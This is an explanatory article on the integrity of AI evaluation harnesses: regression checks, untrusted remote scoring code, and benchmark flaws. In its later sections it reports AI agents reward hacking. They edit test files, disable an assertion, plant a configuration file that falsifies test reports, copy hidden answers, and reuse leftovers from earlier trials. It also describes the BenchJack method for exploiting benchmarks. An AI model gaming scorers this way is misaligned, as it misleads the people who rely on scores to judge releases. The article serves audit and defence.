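# Integrity of Evaluation Harnesses: Untrusted Scoring Code, Changeable Baselines and Regression Checks

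## What an evaluation harness does and where its result can go wrong

An evaluation harness is software that runs a program or an AI model on a set of test cases, scores the outputs and records the result. Developers use harnesses to measure how good a system is and to check that a new version is no worse than the one before. A fall in quality between versions is called a regression, and a regression check is a rule that raises an alert or blocks the release when the harness measures one. If the check misses a regression, a worse system can reach users while the records show no change.

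Regression checks come from software engineering, where they usually run under continuous integration (CI). GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains that programmers frequently commit small changes to a shared repository and a server builds and tests each one, so errors are found while there is still little code to search. AI developers have adopted the practice. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing models that use tools over many steps, recommends running automated evaluations on each change to an agent and each model upgrade. It separates capability evaluations, which should start at a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which should stay near 100%. Once agents reliably pass a capability task, it can move to the regression set.

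### One score from test case to release

Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a convenient example because it has few parts. UK AISI's *Tutorial* builds every evaluation from a dataset of cases, a solver that produces an answer to each case, and a scorer, the code that marks the answers. Each run produces a log.

One of the tutorial's examples is HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense about physical situations. Each case describes the start of a scene, such as a pet groomer at work, and offers several continuations, only one of them right. The harness first loads the cases. The public dataset stores the right answer as a number, so a short function converts it to a letter, and the harness then shuffles the options and updates the letter to match. An off-by-one error in that function would spoil every later score without causing a crash.

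The harness next runs the candidate, the new version under test, and collects its replies. For an agent, it collects more than replies. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

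The scorer then grades the model's answer. For HellaSwag, it compares the letter the model chose with the correct one. Other scorers search the answer for a secret string, run a test suite, or ask a language model to judge it. In the tutorial's example of free-text security advice, a model judges whether the answer agrees with a reference. Unless the user names a different judge, the model under test judges its own answers. This default matters for regression checks because each new candidate would also change the scorer.

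Scoring can also happen long after the run. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how users can store outputs unscored and apply a scorer later, taking it from the original task, a package or any source file. By default, Inspect keeps the old scores and adds the new ones beside them, but an option replaces them. Scoring later saves a good deal of money while someone is developing a scorer. It also makes a score in a log depend on which scorer somebody applied last, so a reader needs the score's provenance, which is a record of the code, data, version and run behind it.

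The last two stages are comparison and release. In TFX, a set of machine-learning pipeline tools built on Google's TensorFlow, a component called the Evaluator handles both. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes how the Evaluator runs the candidate and a baseline, such as the model now serving users, on the same data. If the candidate meets the developer's criteria, the Evaluator marks it "blessed", and the next component may push it to production. The sample configuration uses the latest blessed model as the baseline, so a model blessed by mistake becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

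### The regression rule and four ways to defeat it

Write s_new for the candidate's score, s_base for the baseline score and t for the tolerance, the largest drop that the check lets pass. The basic rule is to raise an alert when

s_base − s_new > t

(For running times and error rates, where lower is better, the two scores change places.) Suppose a suite has 1,000 cases. The last release passed 900 of them, or 90%. The candidate really passes 860, or 86%, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The drop is 4 points, 4 is greater than 2, and the check blocks the release. Here is the same candidate with one thing wrong at a time:

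| What is wrong | s_base | s_new | t | Measured drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 86 | 2 | 4 | Alert; release blocked |
| The scorer passes 30 wrong answers | 90 | 89 | 2 | 1 | No alert |
| The stored baseline is 3 points too low | 87 | 86 | 2 | 1 | No alert |
| The tolerance is 5 points, not 2 | 90 | 86 | 5 | 4 | No alert |
| Someone changes the recorded alert to a pass | 90 | 86 | 2 | 4 | Alert raised; release goes ahead |

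The effects of an inflated score, a deflated baseline and a loose tolerance add up. Let D be the real drop, a the amount by which the harness overstates the candidate's score, b the amount by which it understates the baseline, and c the amount by which the tolerance exceeds its intended value t. The alert fires only if D > t + a + b + c. In the example, errors totaling 2 points are enough to prevent the alert. These could be one point in the scorer and half a point each in the baseline and the tolerance, each too small to draw attention. Altering the record of the alert can hide a drop of any size, because it works even when the inequality holds and the alert fires.

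By the same formula, a scorer that overstates both versions by 3 points leaves the difference between them unchanged. An error distorts the comparison when it favours one version. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes such a case. A newer model tended to limit the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect.

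Working tools expose each of these quantities as a setting. Codecov, a service that tracks how much of a program's code its tests execute, compares each change with the commit it builds on. Codecov's *Status Checks*, in its version 5.0, lists a threshold that serves as the tolerance and an "informational" mode that passes whatever the coverage is. Another option recalculates the baseline when a change deletes code. For example, a project has ten lines, nine of them tested, so its coverage is 90%. A change adds one tested line and deletes three tested lines, which leaves seven of eight lines tested, or 87.5%, and a check with no tolerance fails. The option removes the same three lines from the baseline, which lowers it to six of seven, or 85.7%, and the check shows a gain. The adjustment is reasonable because all the remaining lines that were tested before are still tested. But it moves the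 baseline by more than four points, and a reader who sees only that the check passed will not know which baseline the tool used.

Some rules don't allow the score to drop. MLflow, a toolkit for managing machine-learning models, lets developers require a minimum improvement over the baseline. The sample configuration for TFX sets a tolerance of one ten-billionth, effectively zero, and requires accuracy of at least 0.5. But TFX's Evaluator component skips the comparison when there is no baseline, as on a first run, so only the accuracy minimum applies. Deleting the baseline would presumably have the same effect.

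A system fails closed if it treats anything it cannot verify as a failure. Many checks do the opposite. By default, Codecov passes a commit for which it has received no coverage report. The code-hosting site GitHub lets a project require certain checks before anyone merges a change into a protected branch, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" satisfies the requirement just as "successful" does. These defaults avoid blocking many changes needlessly, but they can also make a test that never ran look like one the candidate passed.

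### Snapshots, content hashes and trust boundaries

A regression check can compare outputs other than numbers. Programmers often check the appearance of a web page, for example, against a snapshot, which is a recorded output that later runs must match. *Snapshot Testing*, part of the documentation for the JavaScript testing tool Jest, describes a reference snapshot stored in a file alongside the test. A mismatch means either that the change is unexpected or that the reference needs an update. Jest cannot determine which, and the programmer who wants the test to pass usually decides.

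Engineers use a content hash, a short digest computed from a file's bytes, to check whether a snapshot, baseline or scorer has changed. In practice, changing even one byte changes the digest. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit procedure that keeps content hashes of an agent's submissions with its tool calls and the scorer's raw output, so that another reader can retrace the result. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as when the digest was computed, not that it was correct then, and a person who can rewrite both the file and the stored digest can make them match. An attestation, a signed statement about how a result was produced, guards against this rewriting if that person cannot access the signing key.

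MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Untrusted data must be validated before it crosses the line. In a harness, the line has to separate the components whose output people rely on from everything an untrusted party can influence.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, draw this line for agent benchmarks. They trust the evaluation host and their own monitoring components. They distrust the agent, its workspace and any code supplied with the task that runs outside the scoring environment, and they trust the scorer only inside its own environment and on validated inputs. Working back from known ways in which agents have cheated on benchmarks, they also arrive at six conditions that software can check:

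- The agent cannot see protected material such as hidden answers.
- It cannot control anything that belongs to the scorer.
- Only declared files pass from the agent to the scorer.
- The reported score comes from the scorer's own output.
- Crashes and malformed outputs count as failures.
- Logs, feedback and leftovers from one run do not leak into the next.

They add a seventh condition, that the accepted evidence means what the benchmark intends, and leave it to judgement.

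One of their cases shows why protecting the scorer is not enough. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which software checks proofs mechanically. The scorer ran in a separate environment and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the agent's submission included a setting that switched off part of Lean's checking, so an invalid proof earned full marks. The scorer worked as designed, but the boundary between it and the agent let the setting through along with the proof.

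### Who can cause a false result

A team that loads a scorer from a package runs whatever the package's author wrote, including any later changes the team accepts. That author can therefore distort s_new without touching the team's project, and can distort s_base too if the same code scores the baseline.

The agent under test should influence s_new only through its output, but it can sometimes also do so through the files and processes around it. NIST's *Background*, from the US standards agency, cites researchers at the evaluator METR who saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. Whether this works depends on how the harness is built. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, a review of transcripts by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that several models edited the test files of SWE-bench Verified,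 a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. The edits did not raise their scores because the harness restores those files before scoring.

A contributor with write access, or an intruder who has stolen it, can reach the stored baseline, the tolerance and the record of the alert, which an agent usually cannot. On GitHub, any person or program with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check. If a project names one application as the only accepted source of a check, GitHub refuses a merge when the status came from anyone else. But administrators are exempt from branch protection unless the project chooses to include them.

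An honest maintainer can get any of the four wrong by mistake. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results that no one could reproduce exactly, and a scorer that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the model scored 95%. If a team had kept the understated 42% as its baseline and tested the next model on the repaired harness, the check would have passed any score above 42%, even one far below 95%. Mistakes can also inflate scores. Shao and colleagues found that an empty submission received full credit in WildClawBench, an agent benchmark, without any trick by the agent. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading version history left over from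 earlier trials.

A defence against one of these parties may not work against another. Restoring the test files defeats an agent that has edited them, but not an intruder who changes the result afterwards. Hashes and signatures can expose the intruder, but a maintainer's faulty scorer will still have valid ones.

### Tampering, weak tests and leaked test data

Tampering means changing the code, data or records that produce a score, so that the score no longer reflects the candidate. A score can also mislead when every component is intact. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe one way this happens, in which a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring without fulfilling the spirit of the task. For instance, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program with a failing assertion, a built-in check that stops the program when some condition is false. The model disabled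 the assertion, and the tests passed. Because the model was free to edit that code and the tests ran as written, the problem was a weak test rather than tampering, and the remedy is a better test.

Reward hacking is the usual name for getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored, without doing the intended task. It partly overlaps with tampering. An agent that rewrites its scorer does both. An intruder who lowers a baseline is tampering but not reward hacking, while o4-mini's disabled assertion is reward hacking without tampering.

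Leaked answers can also distort a result, and the timing of the leak matters. NIST uses "solution contamination" only for cases where an agent finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web for a published walkthrough. Training data contamination happens earlier, when benchmark material gets into a model's training data. The model may then recall answers without internet access or any improper act during the run, so even a perfect log of the run would contain no sign of the problem. This distorts a regression check most when the candidate model was trained on the test cases and the baseline model was not, because only s_new is then inflated. Content hashes can't detect this contamination because the files are correct, so the team needs test cases that were not in the model's training data.

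Someone who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to work out which customer records referred to the same customer. One agent built a method from the records it had been given, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and copied them into the required format. Both submissions passed and received the same reward.

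## Scoring code loaded from outside sources

Many teams load published scoring code instead of writing their own, because the rules of an established metric are fiddly and reimplementing them takes longer. These teams trust the publisher to have written code that computes the right number and does nothing harmful on the machine where it runs.

### Fetching a metric by name

Hugging Face's Python library Evaluate loads its metrics from the Hub, the company's site for sharing models, datasets and code. Von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues (2022) introduced the library in *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* to make evaluations reproducible and to centralise and document the process. If two laboratories load a metric by the same name, their scores should be comparable.

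Hugging Face's *A quick tour* explains that each metric is a separate Python module, stored on the Hub in a kind of repository called a Space. Users reach all of them through one function, `evaluate.load()`. Asking it for "accuracy" or "rouge" sets off these steps:

1. The library searches for a script of that name on the local disk and then on the Hub. The order is visible in an error message that aadelucia, in *Is ROUGE not available anymore from HF?*, posted after both searches had failed and scoring had stopped.
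2. If the script is on the Hub, the library downloads it, either in a version that the user names or in a default version.
3. Python imports the script and so runs it, with the same rights as the rest of the user's program.
4. The script may download more material. BLEURT, a metric that is itself a neural network, needs its trained weights.
5. The harness hands the candidate's outputs and the reference answers to the script, which returns the score.

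Anyone with a Hugging Face account can publish a metric. According to the site's *Creating and sharing a new evaluation*, the metric's author fills in a template, puts all the scoring code in one file and uploads it. Anyone can then use the metric. The procedure includes no code review by another person. Users load a community metric by giving the owner's name and the metric's name.

Users have limited control over the scoring code they load. Hugging Face's *Loading methods* lists an optional `revision` setting that fixes the version of the script. Without it, the library requests the version that matches its own, so two teams with different releases of Evaluate can run different code under the same name. The page lists no setting that requires users to agree before remote code runs. Hugging Face's older route, documented in *Writing a metric loading script*, loaded metrics through the `datasets`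 library, which did have such a setting. A log in the forum thread *HF auto train dataset load_metric error* shows that `datasets` would not load a metric until the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, and it includes advice to read the code first.

Evaluate can also save a score to a file. The sample file in the documentation includes the library's version, Python's version and a Git commit hash, but no field labelled as the metric's revision. A reader could work out the revision from the library's version only if they knew that the user had kept the default.

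Hugging Face now recommends a different library, LightEval, for newer work, and its *Evaluate on the Hub* describes LightEval as more actively maintained. But other harnesses, including Inspect, also run scoring code that someone else supplied, and NeMo Platform's *Define and Run Custom Python Metrics* shows users how to add their own Python scorers.

### Harm to the machine and harm to the score

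Hostile code inside a metric could read passwords, copy the hidden test answers or alter other files. A sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access, limits this damage but doesn't prevent a wrong score, because the code is supposed to return a score. The exact-match metric in Hugging Face's guide takes one line to calculate the number of outputs that equal their references, divided by the number of references. A script that returned 0.9 for every input would be just as short, and would need no files, network access or special permissions.

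Such a scorer defeats a regression check even when the team uses it on both versions. Suppose that it reports k × (true score) + c. The constant c cancels, as with the scorer that overstated both versions by 3 points, but the factor k does not. If the real drop is D, the measured drop is kD, and the alert fires only when

kD > t

If the real drop is 4 points and the tolerance is 2, a scorer with k = 0.5 reports a drop of 2 points and the candidate passes. The script that always returns 0.9 has k = 0, so it hides a drop of any size.

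### Custom code on model-sharing platforms

The best large count of remote code, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), covers models rather than metrics. It examines Python code that runs when a user loads a shared model. Some models need such code because the standard libraries don't yet support their new designs. Much as with a hub metric, a library downloads Python files from a stranger's repository and runs them with the user's permissions.

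The team collected the details of every model repository on five platforms and picked out those with a custom-code tag or characteristic file names. They then traced which files could run during loading, leaving 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They searched these with three programs that look for insecure code and one that looks for known malware patterns. The last column below gives the results from Bandit, one of the three insecure-code scanners.

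| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 2,824 |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 1,968 |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 215 |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 12 |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 12 |

A Bandit flag does not show that code is malicious. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were assert statements, which are a minor style issue in most programs, and the malware scanner mostly matched the signature of a 3D file format. Hugging Face's own upload scanners found nothing in the files that execute during loading. The study is therefore good evidence that people can run a great deal of unreviewed code by loading a model, but weak evidence that much of that code is hostile. Bandit also reported 3,803 unsafe downloads from the Hub in the Hugging Face repositories.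 This finding applies to metrics too, because code that a user has read and accepted may then download something the user has not read.

As of October 2025, only Hugging Face among the five platforms scanned every upload automatically, and only OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution. None of the five isolated custom code while a model loaded. Hugging Face gives organisations a "verified" badge, which confirms their identity but involves no security audit.

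Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 posts in which developers discussed the settings that permit remote code. Some developers thought that fixing a version also granted permission to run the code, or that granting permission also fixed the version. Others believed that permission covered only descriptive data about the model. These misunderstandings would be just as harmful for a team trying to control a remote scorer, because permission determines whether the code runs and the version determines which code it is.

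### When refusing remote code did not stop it

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has a `trust_remote_code` setting that is off by default. Before version 0.38.0, a model repository could sometimes run its own code on the user's machine even with the setting off. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the maintainers' advisory, traces three variants of this flaw to one design error: the setting was checked in the step that downloads a model, but a different step loaded the code. Loading a model from a local folder skipped the download and therefore the check. In another variant, the check examined one repository but the code came from another.

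Another flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-45804*, was that Diffusers checked files before loading them, and the files could change in between. Zaban and Shani (*FaceHugger*, 2026) reported this flaw and a related one to Hugging Face on March 19, 2026, and the fixed version came out on April 30. The fix moved the check into the function that all custom code must pass through.

Zaban and Shani found a similar weakness in Transformers, the company's library for text models. The user has already agreed to run a repository's code, but some loading routes can fetch a newer version than the one the library first looked up. The library prints a warning but still runs the newer code. Naming a fixed version prevents this.

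All of these flaws affected model loading, and none was in Evaluate. But they show that a "no remote code" setting gives little protection unless the check happens where the code runs and covers the exact files that run. A harness that checks a scorer's content hash and then downloads the scorer again would have the same problem.

Hugging Face, which operates the Hub, has also had a break-in. Zaban and Shani report that in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of its data-processing machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or Spaces. Evaluate's metrics are hosted in Spaces, so an intruder able to rewrite them could distort many teams' scores at once.

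### A runtime for scorers that nobody has reviewed

In late May 2026, Langfuse, a platform that records and evaluates the behaviour of AI applications, began running scorers that its customers write in Python or TypeScript. It had to assume that some of this code would be hostile. *Designing the runtime for Langfuse code evaluators* (Wochinger, 2026) explains the design choices in unusual detail.

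Langfuse had four requirements. Each customer's code had to be kept away from other customers' data. The system had to score hundreds of millions of records a day at a reasonable cost. It had to support both programming languages. Organisations that run Langfuse on their own servers had to be able to operate it without a specialist team.

Most of the obvious designs failed one of these requirements. Calling a scorer on the customer's own server would avoid the isolation problem, but every customer would have to maintain a service that handles hundreds of requests a second. A small special-purpose language would be safe but too limited for unusual checks. Running the scorer inside an existing Langfuse process, behind software restrictions, would be fast, but a single bug in those restrictions would expose the company's credentials and other customers' data. Firecracker and gVisor, two well-regarded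 isolation systems, are hard for customers to install. Starting a new Kubernetes container for each run would add seconds to a job that takes a few hundred milliseconds, and ordinary containers share the host's kernel.

Langfuse chose AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs Firecracker for its customers and puts each job in a small virtual machine. Lambda sometimes reuses a machine with anything the previous job left in memory or temporary files, so the team turned on an option that prevents reuse between projects. Scorers have two seconds to run and cannot access the network or use third-party packages. The only credentials in the machine belong to a role that can do little more than write logs.

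Within days, a security researcher reported that a scorer could read the machine's environment variables and return them in the comment attached to a score. Langfuse had put no secrets there, but the team had overlooked that Amazon stores the role's own credentials in the same variables. Somebody took those credentials and tried them from outside. Amazon's monitoring raised an alarm within minutes, and AWS denied every request, so the stolen credentials were useless. This is a single incident reported by the vendor, but it is a fair test of the principle.

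The design protects customers from each other's scorers but does much less for a customer whose own scorer is wrong. Two scorers in the same project may still share a machine. Wochinger accepts this because it exposes nothing that the project could not already see, but that reason doesn't address whether something one scorer leaves in memory could change the next one's result. The ban on packages and network access does remove one source of wrong scores. Langfuse sends the scorer's complete source with each job, so no package author can change the calculation between runs.

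### How honest code changes a score

Research on translation and summarisation has a long record of wrong or incomparable scores from code that nobody meant to be harmful. It begins with BLEU, which has measured machine translation since 2002. BLEU counts how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. As *TensorBLEU* (2025) sets it out, the formula is

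BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

where pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that match the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4, wₙ is the weight for each length, and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short.

The score depends on what the code counts as a word. Suppose a translation system writes "the rich-text editor" and the reference has "the rich-text tool". If the code treats "rich-text" as one word, two of the three words match, or 67%. If it splits "rich-text" into "rich", a hyphen and "text", four of five match, so the same translation scores 80%.

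Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect on real data by scoring one translation system's output in several common ways. Its German-to-English translations scored 31.2, 31.7 or 33.0, depending on how the code split the text. This 1.8-point gap was the largest among twelve language pairs, and the average gap was around 1.0, which is more than many papers report as an improvement. Scores also varied with the number of reference translations. An English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 against one and 25.25 against two. One popular test set existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know it. An early version of Post's own workflow had also altered the reference text by mistake, which shifted scores by half a point.

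The effect on a single sentence can be far larger. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), which studies programs that write comments for source code, gives an example in which splitting the text differently changes the score by more than 15 points under one variant of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the standard reference translations itself, so users never handle them, and splits the text in one fixed way. It also prints a short line recording the settings, the test set and its own version. *TensorBLEU* calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often left out the settings line and still compared scores produced by different code.

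ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, had a worse problem because many of the programs for computing it were wrong. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that used it. Only 35% named the software, and 76% of the packages they cited contained scoring errors. Grusky then ran 17 common packages on about 13,000 summaries of news articles and compared the scores with those from the original 2004 program. All but one of the packages had errors. Some implemented the algorithm incorrectly, and earlier versions of several had swapped the summary and the reference. Extrapolating from the papers that named their software, Grusky estimated that more than 2,000 papers had used a faulty package.

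Different settings also changed scores, even when the code was correct. Some packages reduce words to their stems before comparing them, so that "tests" matches "testing". In Grusky's experiment, this added 1.68 points to ROUGE-1, the version that compares single words, while the top five models on the same task differed by 0.50 on average. *CiteBench* (2022) describes discovering a similar effect by accident while rebuilding earlier systems. Replacing Hugging Face's ROUGE with another package raised two of the scores by about 3 points, largely because the other package stemmed words by default.

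A change like this does the most damage to a regression check when it happens after the baseline is scored but before the candidate is. For example, a summariser might have a stored ROUGE-1 score of 43.0, computed without stemming. The next version is worse and would score 41.5 under the same rules, but the team has since updated its metric package, which now stems words. If stemming adds 1.68 points, the candidate scores 43.18 and the check records a small gain.

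### Pinning, reviewing and testing a scorer

Pinning a scorer means naming the exact version to load. It would prevent the mistake in the last example, and it also keeps out hostile updates, even those from the real owner's stolen account. A commit hash is a better pin than a version name, because a repository's owner can usually attach the same name to different code. A pinned script may still import packages or download model weights whose versions the team has not fixed, and attackers sometimes compromise packages too. Pinning also doesn't correct errors that were there from the start. A team that had pinned one of the faulty packages Grusky identified would have had the same wrong scores every time.

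Pinning a metric to one version preserves any faults in that version, but code review can catch them. Many metrics are short enough to read in a few minutes, and a reader who finds an exact-match metric opening network connections has good reason not to run it. Calculation errors are harder to spot. The source code of ROUGE packages was public for years while hundreds of papers cited faulty ones. Automatic scanners miss such errors because they search for dangerous operations, and a mistaken formula contains none.

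For wrong arithmetic, the direct check is a known-answer test, which runs the scorer on cases whose correct scores the team already has from another source. Even two cases, a perfect output and an empty one, would expose a scorer that always returns 0.9. Subtler errors need more. If a scorer is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all miss the error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

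One package in Grusky's study scored 4% of summaries incorrectly. Ten test cases would miss that error about 66% of the time, and a hundred would miss it less than 2%.

In known-answer tests, the choice of cases and settings matters as much as their number. *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) reported a sanity check in which a new Java version of ROUGE gave the same scores as the original. Grusky later tested a release of the same package with its default settings and found that at least 97% of its scores differed from the original's. The two may have tested different releases or settings, but a team that relied on the earlier check would have trusted scores that were mostly wrong. Another package in Grusky's study always stemmed words, so 46% of its ROUGE-1 scores were wrong when the user didn't want stemming, though all were correct when the user did. A third scored every summary correctly but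 then added random noise to the average, an error that only a test of the final figure would reveal. Known-answer tests also assume that the code isn't malicious, since a malicious scorer could detect a fixed set of test cases and score only those correctly.

A team can check scoring code without known answers by scoring the same outputs with two independent programs and investigating any difference. *CiteBench* reports a discrepancy that was, in effect, found this way. Because the check uses the real outputs, it can reveal errors that a small test set misses. It does not show which program is right, and agreement means little if both programmers copied the same code or misread the same definition. A package's name is not a reliable guide either, since the one correct package in Grusky's study came bundled with an incorrect one of the same name.

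When a team changes its scorer on purpose, the old version can serve as the second implementation. If the team has kept the baseline's outputs, it can score them with both versions before it tests a new candidate. In the summariser example, the score for the stored outputs would have risen from 43.0 to about 44.7 with no change in the model, and the team would have seen that the candidate's 43.18 was a drop of about 1.5 points.

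## Scoring in an environment the tested agent can change

Pinning a scorer and testing it on known answers both rely on the scorer running undisturbed. This is less safe to assume when the candidate's output is a program, because the scorer usually has to run the program to grade it. Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so a scorer that compared each fix with a reference solution would reject many correct answers. No general procedure can decide from a program's text alone whether it will behave correctly. The practical alternative is a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones.

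The harness then has to read the test results. Suppose a function should add two numbers, but the agent's version returns 6 for 2 + 3. The test expects 5, so it fails. That failure is stored only as a value in memory, and later perhaps as a line in a log, in the same environment where the agent's code runs. If that code can alter the value or the log before the harness reads it, it can make the harness record a pass even though the test was correct.

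### The reporting flaw in SWE-bench

For each bug in SWE-bench, the agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. The harness applies the patch inside a Docker container, which holds the software and its dependencies and isolates them from the rest of the machine. It then runs the project's tests in the same container and reads their output. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in this procedure.

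The step that undid the test edits in NIST's logs restores only a fixed list of files. The harness leaves in place other files the agent created, which can include a configuration file that the testing program loads automatically. Such files have legitimate uses, and they can change how the program reports each result. The harness accepts whatever report comes out of the container. Wang and colleagues showed that a patch containing such a file but no repair could pass almost every task.

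The container protects the rest of the machine from the agent's code, but not the score, because the tests run inside it too. If a candidate scores 100% by interfering with the tests and the baseline is 90%, the result is a 10-point gain whatever the candidate's real ability, and a regression check would not raise an alert at any tolerance.

### BenchJack's search for flaws

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the flaws that caused them into eight classes. They then audited ten benchmarks and obtained high scores on them without doing the tasks. The last column below shows how many benchmarks had each class of flaw as a main cause of those scores. Some benchmarks had two main flaws.

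| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, or even a process | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs data from the agent as code | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's answer sways the language model that judges it | 0 |
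| Weak string matching | A wrong answer can contain the text that the scorer looks for | 1 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer checks for something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts a signal that the agent can influence | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | 0 |

FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, had both of the most common flaws. Its harness read the final score from a file in a folder where the agent could also write, and did not check who had written the file. In MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, a crash inside the scorer produced an empty score that later code did not treat as a failure, so the harness did not fail closed.

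The team's auditing program, BenchJack, guides a coding agent through three stages. In the first, the agent sets up the benchmark, finds the scoring code, lists the tasks and maps where data from a tested agent reaches the scorer. In the second, it goes through the eight classes and records the location and severity of each suspected flaw. Simple pattern-matching tools help here but miss most logic errors.

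In the last stage, the auditor writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. Altering the harness beforehand does not count. The resulting score helps check the audit itself, because a language model can easily report a flaw that isn't there, while a near-perfect score from a program that solves nothing is strong evidence of a real one.

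BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, which covered programming, web navigation, desktop computing and other work. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90% because the tasks are more varied. BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but this count is weaker evidence than the scores because it comes from BenchJack's own scan and includes flaws that may be harmless alone. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can distort a score more than dozens that affect one task each.

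In April 2026, at an earlier stage of the project, the team published a blog post about near-perfect scores on eight benchmarks. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* summarises that post. The post belongs to the same line of work as the later result, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

### What survived patching

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, using the exploit and the list of flaws. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, so rerunning only those would have suggested that nearly everything was fixed. But when the team ran BenchJack again on the repaired benchmarks, it found new exploits, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, were still highly exploitable.

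The paper attributes the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. Repairs held up better in benchmarks that already separated the agent well from the scorer and read the agent's output in a strict format. Where the agent and the scorer shared a process, a repair could block one route of attack, but the shared process left others open.

The team continued with four favourable cases, the benchmarks whose first repairs had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on all four, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a stronger agent might find one. The figure also does not measure whether honest solutions still pass after the repairs, which maintainers would need to know.

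Wang and colleagues also turned their eight classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One item, which any team could easily carry out, is to submit empty answers to every task and look for scores above zero. This test would have revealed that WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission. It would have missed the reporting flaw in SWE-bench, because the agent has to submit something that changes the report. For flaws of that kind, the checklist recommends running the evaluation code outside the agent's container, as SplitBench does.

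### Exploitable benchmarks and published scores

BenchJack shows that a false score was possible but does not measure how often one occurred. It was designed to cheat, while most published scores come from models that were asked to do the task. To show that a particular score is false, someone has to find a shortcut in the record of the run and show that it earned credit.

Shao and colleagues looked for this evidence in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, most of them by Claude Opus 4.8. A language model examined each run, and a positive finding required proof that the benchmark had left a shortcut open and had given credit for the result. Four of the benchmarks were also in the BenchJack study:

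| Benchmark | Runs audited | Misleading scores | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | Not preselected |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |

All 23 of the SWE-bench Verified cases involved access to a published answer. None involved a false test report, which is how BenchJack passed almost every task. Scoring failures did occur in Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE. In one Terminal-Bench task, the evaluator kept information it should have cleared, which gave the agent a loophole. The counts may be somewhat low, because the same method missed 9 of 38 cases that people had identified by hand on a different benchmark. Even so, real agents seem to cheat on these benchmarks in far fewer runs than BenchJack's exploits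 would allow, and often in a different way.

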